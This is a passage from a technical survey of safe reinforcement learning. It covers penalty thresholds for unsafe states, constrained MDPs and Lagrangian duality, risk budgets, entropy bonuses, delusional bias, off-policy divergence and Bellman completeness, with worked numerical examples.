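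Ignoring inf V loosens the bound only slightly when the planning horizon is short. For the shelf robot with τ = 1 and T_f = 1, the continuous-time version of the worst-case bound is 4.44, and the exact threshold is 4.42. At τ = 100, the bound is 102 and the exact threshold is only 5.9, because the bound is calculated as if a safe robot collected −1 forever, when it actually reaches the far end after five time units.

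Thomas and colleagues estimate r_min and r_max from the rewards observed so far and update the penalty C as training proceeds. In their experiments they set γ to 0.99 and H to 10, so the factor 1/γ^H was only 1.11. With the satellite's discount factor, it would have been 165. Their estimate of C still depends on a guess about H, and it can be too low if the program has not yet encountered the most extreme rewards.

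### The Minmax penalty

A bound that uses only r_min and r_max applies to every task whose rewards lie in that range. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) study the smallest penalty for unsafe states that has this property, making optimal controllers safe regardless of the task rewards. They call it the Minmax penalty. In their setting, each episode ends in a safe or an unsafe goal state and moves can be partly random, so a safe controller is one that minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

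The Minmax penalty is related to two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest average time to end an episode, among controllers that always end it eventually. The controllability c measures how much the choice of controller affects the chance of failure. If two controllers differ in safety at all, their failure probabilities differ by at least c in some state.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal in one step with a 10 per cent chance of falling into lava, or by a detour of ten steps with no risk. All task rewards lie between −1 and 0. Here D is 10 and c is 0.1. The short route can bring at most 10 more reward than the detour, and its expected penalty is 0.1p. Any penalty above 10/0.1 = 100 therefore makes the detour better, whatever the task. The same reasoning gives a sufficient penalty for other environments, provided that the range of rewards includes 0:

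p > (r_max − r_min) D / c

Long episodes raise this bound because they allow task rewards to differ more. Low controllability raises it because a riskier controller incurs the penalty only slightly more often than a safer one. In a deterministic environment, c is 1, since a controller either fails from a given state or does not.

In the lava example, the Minmax penalty is also 100. No penalty below 100 is enough for a task that gives 0 for the short route and −1 for each step of the detour. But if every step on both routes gives −1, the detour's total reward is only 9 lower than the short route's, and any penalty above 90 is enough. If every step gives 0, any positive penalty is enough. So a penalty below the Minmax value is unsafe for at least one task in the range, but may be adequate for the task at hand.

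Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the Minmax penalty lies between two bounds based on D and c, and that a program can learn both quantities by evaluating controllers. Computing the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known, and most computer scientists expect none exists.

The reason to use the smallest safe penalty is to limit learning time. Experiments on a chain-walk, a small system whose states form a chain, measured how often the optimal controller failed at different penalties and how many steps the program took to find it. Penalties that were too small could leave the controller unsafe, while those that were too large could prolong learning. The exact theory does not account for this effect on learning time.

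The most recent version of the method, from *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), drops D and c. It tracks the highest and lowest state values that the program has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty for unsafe transitions, so the penalty changes as the estimates do. It works with any standard learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

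The difference between the values reflects how much is at stake in the task, but it may not account for low controllability. In the lava example with a reward of −1 per step, the detour guarantees a return of at least −10 from the start, and no state has a value above 0. With accurate estimates, the penalty is therefore at most 10. The short route is worth at least −1 − 0.1 × 10 = −2, which is better than −10, so the optimal controller still takes it, with its 10 per cent risk of falling into the lava.

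The rule can also raise the penalty far beyond what is necessary. In the three-state example, staying in A is worth 2. The only action in B leads to failure, and the rule replaces that action's reward with −p, so B is worth −p. The rule then sets the new penalty to the difference between these values, p + 2, which lowers the value of B again. The penalty grows by 2 with each update until the program stops revising its estimate for B.

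## What changes when some risk is allowed or actions are random?

The theorem on finite penalties applies to controllers that never fail. A drone in gusty wind may have no such controller, in which case its designer has to accept a small probability of a crash. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to disturbances as long as there are states from which the system can stay safe whatever the disturbance. If there are none, they suggest limiting the risk, but a fixed penalty cannot reliably enforce such a limit. Random actions cause a related problem, because many learning algorithms reward a controller for varying its actions, even where one of those actions leads to failure.

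### Capping an expected cost

A Markov decision process is the usual model of a system with randomness. The state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each action and a limit d on the expected total:

maximise J_r(u) subject to J_c(u) ≤ d

J_r(u) is the expected discounted reward of controller u, and J_c(u) is its expected discounted cost. If the cost is 1 on entering the failure set and 0 otherwise, J_c is the expected discounted risk, and setting d = 0 gives the constrained problem of the earlier sections.

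Because the limit applies to an average, a controller can respect it and still take some unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The paper therefore also checks each action against a threshold calculated from the remaining budget and time.

The usual solution method, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises, replaces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

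min over λ ≥ 0 of max over u of { J_r(u) − λ (J_c(u) − d) }

For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the inner maximisation is a penalised problem with penalty λ. Unlike a fixed-penalty method, the algorithm adjusts λ, raising it when the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit.

Strong duality means that this min-max has the same value as the constrained problem. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved it for constrained reinforcement learning, provided that some controller stays strictly below the limit. The proof relies on randomisation. If a controller tosses a coin at the start to choose between two others, its expected return and cost are the averages of theirs. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit d. The optimal multiplier is the slope of this function, the rate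 at which the best return grows as the limit is raised.

If a controller's cost is δ below the limit, the optimal multiplier is at most 1/δ times the difference between the best permitted controller's return and that controller's return. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses this to derive a bound of 1/δ when all values lie between 0 and 1.

### Why the right penalty can still give an unsafe controller

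Strong duality makes the optimal values of the two problems equal, but it does not make every solution safe, as Massiani and colleagues show with a two-action example. The safe action keeps the system where it is and gives no reward. The risky action leads to failure one step later, with a reward of 1, and the penalty p follows one step after that. The discount factor is 0.1 and the allowed discounted risk is 0.01.

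Let θ be the probability of taking the risky action at the start. The return and the discounted risk are both 0.1θ, so the limit requires θ ≤ 0.1. The best permitted controller takes the risky action with probability 0.1 and has a return of 0.01. The penalised return is

0.1θ − 0.01pθ = 0.1θ (1 − 0.1p)

If the penalty p is below 10, the best choice is θ = 1, which carries a risk ten times the limit. If p is above 10, the best choice is θ = 0, which earns nothing. At exactly 10, every θ from 0 to 1 scores 0. This is the only penalty that makes θ = 0.1 optimal, but it makes θ = 1, where failure is certain, equally good, so a learning algorithm could return either.

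The multiplier here is 1, because a penalty of 10 that arrives a step after failure is worth 1 at the moment of failure. Adding back the constant λd = 1 × 0.01 gives 0.01, the best permitted return, so strong duality holds. The bound on the multiplier is also exact. The controller that never takes the risky action stays 0.01 below the limit and gives up a return of 0.01, so the bound is 0.01/0.01 = 1.

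This calculation is for a single choice. If the system faced the same choice at every step until it failed, the right probability would be 1/11, but the penalty that produces the tie would still be 10.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, in general, every solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalised problem at the optimal multiplier, but the penalised problem may have other solutions. An ordinary penalised problem always has a deterministic optimal controller, whereas the constrained problem may need a random one. A random choice is optimal under a penalty only if the alternatives are equally good, so in that case the penalised problem has several solutions. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) showed that little randomness is needed, because with M constraints some optimal controller uses at most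 M more actions in total than a deterministic one.

### Why zero risk is different

If the allowed risk in the two-action example is 0, the only permitted controller has θ = 0. Any penalty above 10 makes this controller the unique optimum, so there is no need to find an exact penalty.

A risk limit of zero is easier to handle than a positive one because it applies to every trajectory separately. An average of non-negative risks can be zero only if each risk is zero, so a controller cannot offset a risky trajectory with a safe one. The constrained problem therefore becomes an unconstrained problem inside the viability kernel. Massiani and colleagues note that such a problem has a deterministic optimal controller that does not depend on where the system is likely to start. Both properties can fail when the limit is positive.

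The standard duality result does not cover this case because it assumes that some controller has a risk strictly below zero, which is impossible, and its bound on the multiplier, 1/δ, grows without limit as δ shrinks. The finite threshold instead comes from the bounded time to failure.

### Why the Bellman identity can fail with exact values

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) showed that a limit on expected cost can also break the Bellman identity. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces Haviv's example with numbers. The system runs forever and is judged by its average reward per step, and the expected share of time it spends in bad states must not exceed 0.125.

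From the starting state x, the system has a 50% chance of moving into a group of states that it can never leave. There it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the controller chooses between two actions. Action a earns 10 per step. Action b earns 20 per step, but the system spends 10% of its time in bad states.

A controller that starts at y should choose b, because 0.1 is below the limit, but a controller that starts at x cannot choose b there, because its expected share would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is over the limit. It has to choose a, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. Combining the value of starting at y, 20, with the 0 from the other branch would give 10 instead of 5. The values are exact, but the best plan from x is no longer the best plan once the system reaches y.

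Chong and colleagues restore the identity by changing the limit at y. The other branch uses up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the allowance, which leaves 0.025. Since the system reaches y only half the time, the limit there is 0.025/0.5 = 0.05, which rules out b. If the value function takes the remaining allowance as well as the state, then

v(x, 0.125) = ½ v(other branch, 0.2) + ½ v(y, 0.05) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5

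The two new allowances average to the old one. In general, a controller that tracks its allowance must also choose how to divide it among the possible next states.

This solution is consistent but can produce strange behaviour. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 0.3. If they do not win the lottery, careful spending keeps the share at 0.2. If the chance of winning is 1 in 100, a winner could be broke all the time without pushing the expected share above 0.3, so the optimal plan after a win is to squander the money. Similarly, a robot with an allowed failure probability of 1 per cent may crash every time it meets a situation that arises in 1 per cent of runs, provided it never fails otherwise.

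Haviv's remedy was to require the limit to hold in every run, except for a set of runs with probability zero. A plan that meets this requirement from x also meets it from every state the plan can reach. But no controller can meet it in Haviv's own example, because half of all runs end up in the branch with a share of 0.2. Chong and colleagues conclude that a limit should apply only to consequences the controller can influence. At y, that means ignoring the other branch and choosing b.

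None of this affects the penalised problem when the multiplier is fixed, because the problem then has a single combined reward and satisfies the Bellman identity on the original states. But the right multiplier depends on the starting state, and a controller that is optimal for that multiplier may still exceed the limit.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

When the limit must hold in every run, the controller can simply keep an account. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a problem with a limit on discounted loss then becomes a standard one that dynamic programming can solve. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget b to the state and updates it after each cost c:

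new b = (b − c) / γ

Dividing by γ restates the remaining budget in the next step's terms, because later costs are discounted. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 1, incurring a cost of 0.1 leaves (1 − 0.1)/0.9 = 1, so the controller can incur a cost of 0.1 at every step forever.

Adding the remaining budget to the state turns the limit into a safety constraint like those in the earlier sections. Failure means the budget becomes negative, and the viability kernel contains the pairs of state and budget from which the controller can prevent this. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reviews several methods that use this approach, including Sauté RL, which combines the remaining budget with a modified reward.

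The conditions for a finite penalty still need checking, because a small shortfall in the budget can take a long time to show. Suppose the system must use 0.1 units of its budget at every step and starts with 0.999 when it needs 1. The shortfall grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per step, so the budget becomes negative only after 66 steps. A smaller initial shortfall takes longer to show, and the time to failure has no upper bound unless the budget changes in fixed increments.

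### Limiting the probability of ever failing

Designers often want to limit the probability that the system ever fails, without discounting later failures. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, minimise an expected discounted cost while keeping this probability at or below ε. If every step carried at least a fixed positive chance of failure, the system would eventually fail with certainty and no controller could meet the limit. They show that a controller can meet it even when disturbances are unlimited in size, for instance if the disturbances shrink as the system settles.

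The best action in this problem depends on more than the current position. Once the system has failed, there is nothing left to protect and only the cost matters. And because the cost is discounted but the failure probability is not, the balance between them shifts with time. Cordiano and colleagues add three variables to the state x:

- ξ is 1 as long as the system has never failed, and 0 afterwards.
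- ψ is 1 only at the moment of the first failure.
- φ starts at 1 and is multiplied by γ at each step, so it records how heavily the present cost is discounted.

A run contains at most one first failure, so the expected sum of ψ over all steps is exactly the probability of ever failing. The limit becomes an ordinary limit on an expected sum, strong duality holds under the usual condition, and for any fixed multiplier λ the Bellman identity holds on the enlarged state s = (x, ξ, ψ, φ):

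J(s, λ) = min over a of { φ ℓ(x, a) + λψ + average of J(next s, λ) }

Here ℓ is the cost of a step and J is the lowest expected total.

The undiscounted penalty λ applies in full however late the system fails. For a deterministic system with no allowed risk, this removes the need for a bound on the time to failure. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, leaving the kernel can gain at most 2R/(1 − γ) over staying in it, so any larger penalty is enough. In the drifting system with τ = 0.5, where no finite discounted penalty worked, an undiscounted penalty above 0.5 would. The controller does need the extra variable φ to weigh its remaining rewards against the penalty.

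Cordiano and colleagues also claim that their algorithm, which alternates between solving for the controller and adjusting λ, converges to an optimal deterministic controller within the risk limit. Their proof assumes that the risk of the successive controllers converges, which need not happen. In the two-action example, the allowed risk is 0.01, but each controller the algorithm produces has a risk of either 0.1 or 0. With a constant step size, λ therefore rises in proportion to 0.09 after a risky controller and falls in proportion to 0.01 after a safe one. About one controller in ten is risky, however long the algorithm runs. The average risk over the iterations equals the limit, but no single controller has that risk. Smaller steps reduce the swings in λ but don't stop the switching between controllers.

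In a simulation, the method used neural networks to drive a vehicle around a rectangular obstacle, with an allowed collision probability of 0.1. From one starting point, the vehicle hit the obstacle in 4.5 per cent of 200 runs, at an average cost of 528. With a controller that planned six steps ahead against 25 sampled disturbances, it hit the obstacle in 17 per cent of runs, at a cost of 672. That controller took an average of 2.94 s per decision, compared with 0.01 s for the learned controller. After a collision, the learned controller ignored the obstacle and took the lowest-cost route to the target, as the enlarged state implies.

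The networks did not meet the limit from every starting point. Of 185 starting points, 168 had a measured collision rate of at most 0.1, another 11 had rates up to 0.2, and the remaining six had rates between 0.2 and 0.71. Cordiano and colleagues attribute such deviations to approximation errors and limited data.

### When the controller is rewarded for randomness

Many reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly a controller spreads its choices: it is 0 if the controller always picks the same action and ln n if it picks n actions equally often. With S(x, u) as the discounted sum of entropies along the trajectory, the penalised problem becomes

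maximise the average of G(x, u) + α S(x, u) − p ρ(x, u)

The temperature α sets the weight of the entropy bonus. The optimal controller chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(q(x, a)/α), where q(x, a) is the value of taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards, including future bonuses. An exponential is never zero, so every action has a positive probability, even one that takes the system out of the viability kernel. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues point out that no finite penalty therefore gives exact safety.

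In the two-action example, with a bonus for the first choice only, the odds of the risky action are

θ / (1 − θ) = exp( 0.1 (1 − 0.1p) / α )

| Penalty | θ at α = 0.01 | θ at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.000045 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.000000002 | 0.12 |
| 110 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.000045 |

Without the bonus, any penalty above 10 gives θ = 0. With the bonus, θ approaches 0 as the penalty grows but never reaches it. If the temperature is ten times higher, the amount by which the penalty exceeds 10 must also be ten times larger to have the same effect.

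Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues proved a general version for deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions. For any temperature and any small number δ, every penalty above some finite threshold keeps the probability of each action that leaves the kernel at or below δ. Inside the kernel, the controller also comes as close as desired to the best safe controller with the same entropy bonus. As in the proof without entropy, raising the penalty pushes the value of leaving the kernel ever further below the value of staying, so the probability of leaving divided by the probability of staying goes to zero.

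A finite penalty can still make the most likely action safe. With n actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/n, so it cannot leave the kernel if δ is smaller than 1/n. A designer can therefore train with random actions and then deploy a controller that always takes the most likely one. Even with a small δ, the random controller itself can be unsafe over many steps because the risk accumulates. If it leaves the kernel with probability 0.001 at each step, it has a 63 per cent chance of leaving within 1,000 steps.

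The entropy bonus also tends to keep the system away from the edge of the kernel. In a state where only three of four actions are safe, a safe controller's entropy is at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10, compared with ln 4 ≈ 1.39 where all four are safe. In a grid world with a cliff, the controllers of Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues took longer routes to avoid such states, and the detours grew with the temperature. The most likely actions also withstood more added noise in their pendulum and hopper tests. But at a fixed penalty, a high enough temperature makes the controller unsafe.

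When some risk is allowed, the bonus also removes the tie. With α = 0.01, a penalty of about 12.2 makes θ = 0.1, exactly the allowed risk, the only optimum. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that adding a strictly convex regularisation term makes the solution unique in general. The solution is then optimal for the reward plus the bonus, not for the reward alone.

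Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, use this smoothness to search for the multiplier. They prove that with an entropy bonus and exact values, raising the multiplier never makes the controller less safe, so an algorithm can find the right multiplier by repeatedly halving an interval. This guarantee may fail when the values are estimated from data. Their algorithm also clips its estimates to a plausible range. The clipped values of reward and safety no longer add up to the value of a single combined reward, so the penalised problem is not an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, even for a fixed multiplier.

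## Why does the Bellman identity fail with neural networks?

The Bellman identity holds because a controller can choose its action in each state without changing its choices elsewhere. Value iteration also needs to be able to store any values the identity produces. A table with an entry for each state meets both requirements, but a neural network with a fixed number of weights may meet neither. Researchers often group both problems under approximation error, although their causes and remedies differ. A limited family of controllers can make the identity false even when every value is exact. If only the family of value functions is limited, the identity remains true, but repeated updates may move away from its solution. Both problems also arise in tasks without a failure set, so the examples below leave safety aside.

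### A controller that must treat two states alike

Take a system with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.9:

| State | Action L | Action R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reward 0, go to state 2 | reward 0, end |
| 2 | reward 0, end | reward 1, end |

A controller that can tell the states apart takes L in state 1 and R in state 2, so the values are 0.9 and 1. Now suppose the controller must treat both states alike, as a network does if it is too small to separate them. Always taking L earns 0 from either state. Always taking R earns 0 from state 1 and 1 from state 2. The best obtainable values are therefore 0 and 1, but the Bellman identity gives state 1 a value of

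max { 0 + 0.9 × 1, 0 } = 0.9

No permitted controller can earn this, because reaching state 2 requires L and collecting the reward there requires R.

Randomising helps a little. Let θ be the probability of taking L, which must again be the same in both states. From state 1, the controller earns the reward only if it takes L and then R, so its expected return is 0.9θ(1 − θ), which is largest at θ = 0.5, where it is 0.225. From state 2, the expected return is 1 − θ, which is largest at θ = 0, where it is 1. The identity therefore still gives 0.9 for state 1, although the best achievable value is 0.225.

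For any single controller, the arithmetic is consistent. With θ = 0.5, state 2 is worth 0.5 and state 1 is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. This version of the identity, which describes one fixed controller instead of the best one, holds however limited the family is. The maximum causes the trouble, because the best value from state 1 and the best value from state 2 belong to different controllers. If v(x) is the best return that any permitted controller can obtain from x, only an inequality remains:

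v(x) ≤ max over a of { r(x, a) + γ v(f(x, a)) }

The inequality holds because no permitted controller can achieve more than v from the next state. The right-hand side is therefore at least as large as the value a permitted controller can achieve, and it may be larger.

The best controller now also depends on where the system starts. Without restrictions, one controller is optimal from every state. In the example, θ = 0.5 is best from state 1 and θ = 0 is best from state 2. When the system starts in state 1 with probability m, always taking R is best if m is at most 10/19 (about 0.53). At m = 0.9, the best θ is 0.44. The choice of starting states for training therefore also determines which controller counts as optimal. The best controller also depended on the starting state in Haviv's constrained example, where a limit on expected cost linked the choices in different states. Here, the shared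 weights link them.

Giving the controller a memory does not fully solve the problem. If it could count its steps, it could take L first and R second, and earn the full 0.9 from state 1. But it would also take L first when it starts in state 2, and earn nothing.

### Delusional bias

Many learning algorithms apply the maximum anyway. Q-learning, the best known, estimates the value q(x, a) of each action in each state. After every observed step, it moves the estimate towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. This causes an error when the update assumes future actions that no available controller can combine. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) call this error delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*.

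Their main example has four states in a row, no discounting, and two actions, which we can call "stop" and "continue". Continuing moves the system to the next state, and continuing from state 4 ends the episode with a reward of 2. Stopping ends the episode with no reward, except in state 1, where it pays 0.3 and has a 10 per cent chance of sending the system to state 4. The estimates depend on only two weights:

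| State | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₂ | 0.8 w₁ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 w₁ |
| 3 | 0 | −w₁ |
| 4 | w₂ | −w₁ |

Continuing everywhere would earn 2, but the controller would need a positive w₁ to continue in state 2 and a negative w₁ to continue in state 3. The best controller these weights allow, with w₁ = −2 and w₂ = 0.5, stops in state 1 and continues in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

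Q-learning does not find these weights. When Lu and colleagues ran it with random exploratory actions half the time, it settled near w₁ = −0.235 and w₂ = 0.279. With these weights, stopping in state 4 appears to be worth 0.279 and continuing only 0.235, so the controller stops there and earns 0.3 in total. A high estimate for continuing in state 3 raises the target for continuing in state 2. Fitting that target pushes w₁ up, which lowers the state 3 estimate the target was computed from. This conflict keeps w₁ close to 0 and makes continuing in state 4 look worse than it is. When Lu and colleagues removed the inconsistent updates, Q-learning found the controller that earns 0.5.

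They also devised an algorithm that avoids the error. It stores several values for each state and action, together with the set of controllers for which each value is correct. In the two-state example above, L in state 1 is worth 0.9 for controllers that take R in state 2 and 0 for those that take L there. No controller in the first group can take L in state 1, so the algorithm deletes the 0.9 and keeps the correct value, 0. It chooses the best controller only after it works back to the starting state. Because it stores the values in a table, it isolates the effect of limited controllers from any error in representing values.

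A test in small grid worlds shows how much the bias can reduce a controller's return. The value functions were linear in randomly drawn features, four for a 4 × 4 grid and five for a 5 × 5 grid. Approximate value iteration and Q-learning produced controllers with an expected return of zero in 9 of 10 trials on the smaller grid and all 10 on the larger. The consistent algorithm, using the same features, found controllers almost as good as the best unrestricted controller.

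Delusional bias is easy to confuse with overestimation, which occurs because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Double Q-learning reduces overestimation by using one set of estimates to pick the action and another to evaluate it. It does not reduce delusional bias, which persists even with perfect data.

Lu and colleagues argue that larger networks do not solve the problem either. Any fixed network has a finite VC dimension d, the largest number of choices for which it can produce every combination, so with d + 1 choices there is always a combination it cannot produce. This limit may not affect a particular task, because a large enough network can express any choice of actions on a given finite set of states, and a missing combination matters only if a good plan requires it. Lu and colleagues left open how common delusional bias is in practice.

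Checking whether a deep network can express a given set of choices is NP-hard, so the exact remedy doesn't scale. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a search over several candidate value functions, each fitted to targets consistent with its own assumptions about future actions. Another option is to adjust the controller's weights directly, using complete returns. From state 1 of the two-state example, this means maximizing 0.9θ(1 − θ), which peaks at θ = 0.5, without maximizing separately at each state.

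### When the updated values do not fit the network

Fixing the controller isolates the other problem by removing the choice of action. From state 1, the system always moves to state 2. In state 2, it stays with probability 0.9 and ends with probability 0.1. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The value function has a single weight w and estimates the values of the two states as w and 2w, so setting w = 0 gives the true values exactly.

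Suppose γ = 0.9 and training starts from w = 10, so the estimates are 10 for state 1 and 20 for state 2. The Bellman update gives 0.9 × 20 = 18 for state 1 and 0.9 × 0.9 × 20 = 16.2 for state 2. The largest error has fallen from 20 to 18, as the contraction property guarantees. But no value of w produces both 18 and 16.2, because the estimate for state 2 is always twice the estimate for state 1. Training must therefore replace the updated values with a function from the available family, a step called projection.

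If training fits only the first state, it sets w to 18 and the estimates become 18 and 36. The largest error is now 36, almost twice what it was before the update. In general,

new w = 2γw

so w grows by a factor of 1.8 per round and exceeds 3,500 after ten. Whenever γ is above 0.5, the estimates diverge from any starting point except 0. Smaller steps do not help. If training moves w only a fraction α of the way to its target, each round multiplies it by 1 + α(2γ − 1), which is still greater than 1.

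*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the correct solution in a similar two-state system as a repelling equilibrium. An update that starts exactly there stays there, but any deviation grows.

### Off-policy divergence

Off-policy learning, which means learning about one controller from another's data, can easily fit only the first state. Suppose the data come from an older controller that always took a different action in state 2 than the present controller does. The data then include the step from state 1 to state 2, but not the step the present controller takes next. Training repeatedly raises the estimate for state 1 to match the estimate for state 2, which it never corrects.

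Using data from both states may not prevent divergence. *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives a counterexample in which each round fits both states by least squares, with equal weight on each. In the system above, one such round changes w from 10 to 10.08, so the estimates still diverge, but very slowly. Data from the present controller would contain ten visits to state 2 for every visit to state 1, since the system stays in state 2 for ten steps on average. Weighting the errors in that proportion changes w from 10 to 8.34 in one round, and the estimates converge to the true values.

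| Data used for the fit | Factor by which w changes per round |
|---|---|
| State 1 only | 1.80 |
| Both states equally | 1.008 |
| In proportion to the controller's visits | 0.83 |

Training can diverge even when the value function has enough weights to represent any set of values for the states. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives an example with seven states and eight weights. The data cover all states equally, but the controller under evaluation always goes to the seventh. Ordinary small-step updates diverge because each step that improves the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others. A complete least-squares fit in every round would converge, since it could match the updated values exactly.

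These examples arise from combining function approximation, off-policy data and bootstrapping (updating estimates from other estimates). Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, point out that each of the three can vary in degree. For example, a program can bootstrap less often or use data closer to what the current controller would generate.

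### Bellman completeness

A family of value functions is Bellman complete if the Bellman update of every function in the family also belongs to the family. Projection then changes nothing, and training with enough data behaves like exact value iteration. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) measures how far a family falls short of this by its inherent Bellman error. If the same family F represents the values before and after the update, this is

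ε_B = max over f in F of min over g in F of ‖g − Tf‖

where T is the Bellman update. The inner minimum is the distance from an updated function to the nearest available one, and the outer maximum takes the worst case. In the example with estimates w and 2w, the update of (10, 20) is (18, 16.2). Measured by the largest difference, the nearest available function is (11.4, 22.8), which is off by 6.6 in both states. The distance grows in proportion to w, so the inherent Bellman error of this family is infinite.

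Completeness is usually a stronger condition than realisability, which requires only that the family contain the true value function. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a review of learning from fixed datasets, explains that completeness implies realisability for a finite family. The converse fails in the example above, where the family contains the true values but training still diverges.

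Adding functions to a family always preserves realisability but can destroy completeness. With zero rewards, a family containing only the zero function is complete, because the Bellman update of zero is zero. Adding the functions for all other values of w makes the family incomplete. Allowing a separate number for each state makes it complete again. A designer therefore can't assume that a somewhat larger network will be closer to completeness.

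*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) traces this assumption to 2008 work by Munos and Szepesvári, who needed it to control how errors grow from one iteration to the next. It also cites a 2022 proof by Foster and colleagues that realisability and data with good coverage are not enough for efficient learning from a fixed dataset.

Completeness can be unnecessary if the program has more information about how often the controller visits each state. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) weights each data point by how often the controller under evaluation would visit it, relative to how often it appears in the recorded data. This weighting reduced the factor from 1.008 to 0.83 in the table. The paper's error bound includes the error in these weights multiplied by the family's shortfall from completeness or from realisability,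 whichever is smaller. With exact weights that term disappears, leaving the error from limited data and from any failure to represent the true values.

When the program is also improving the controller, the right weights keep changing. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) handles this for controllers with an entropy bonus. Its weighting makes the updates contract near the optimal solution, and gradually lowering the temperature extends the guarantee to any starting point. The weights are hard to estimate in practice, especially for states that the dataset barely covers.

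### Why a small Bellman error can hide a large value error

Minimising the Bellman error directly, as Baird proposed, also prevents divergence. For the estimates w and 2w, the Bellman error in state 1 is w − 2γw, which is zero only at w = 0 when γ = 0.9. Gradient descent on its square therefore moves w towards 0, the correct value. The Bellman error also seems useful as a measure of progress because a program can calculate it from its data, whereas calculating the value error requires the true values, which are unknown.

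However, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that it is a poor substitute. Let Δ(x) be the value error in state x. For a fixed controller in a deterministic system,

Bellman error in x = Δ(x) − γ Δ(next state)

so errors with the same sign largely cancel. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that is too high by 1 in every state has a Bellman error of only 0.01. If the errors instead alternate between +1 and −1 along the trajectory, the Bellman error is 1.99 in size. Both estimates are equally wrong, but one has a Bellman error 199 times as large as the other.

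They prove that, over the states the controller visits, the average size of the value error lies between 1/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 − γ) times the average size of the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99 and an average Bellman error of 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

Even this wide range applies only when the data cover every relevant state. Suppose all rewards are 0 and the dataset contains a single step, from state 1 to state 2. Estimates of 99 for state 1 and 100 for state 2 satisfy the Bellman identity on this dataset, because 99 = 0.99 × 100, but both true values are 0. Any other pair in the same ratio also fits, so the value error can be any size even when the Bellman error is zero.

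Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on five simulated robots, including a humanoid. They estimated the values of a fully trained controller from datasets collected by that controller or by noisier versions of it. The simulator was deterministic, so they could calculate the Bellman error exactly, and they obtained the true values by running the controller.

They compared methods that use the identity differently. Bellman residual minimisation changes the estimates on both sides of the identity to bring them closer together. Fitted Q-evaluation fits the left side while holding the right side fixed, then updates the right side. The table gives the results for the humanoid. Noise is both the probability of a random action and the size of the disturbance added to other actions. The Bellman error is a mean square, and the value error is relative to the average true value.

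| Noise in the data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

At the highest noise level, residual minimisation had a Bellman error almost 7,000 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation's, but its value error was about six times larger. The pattern was similar for the other robots, and fitted Q-evaluation had the lower value error on every noisy dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the difference to states missing from the data. Residual minimisation can change the estimates for those states to make the identity hold, whereas fitted Q-evaluation keeps them fixed during each fit and depends on the network generalising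 sensibly.

When the data came from the controller itself, the Bellman error correlated strongly with the value error among functions trained by the same method. A designer may therefore be able to use the Bellman error to monitor a training run on such data, but not to choose between methods.

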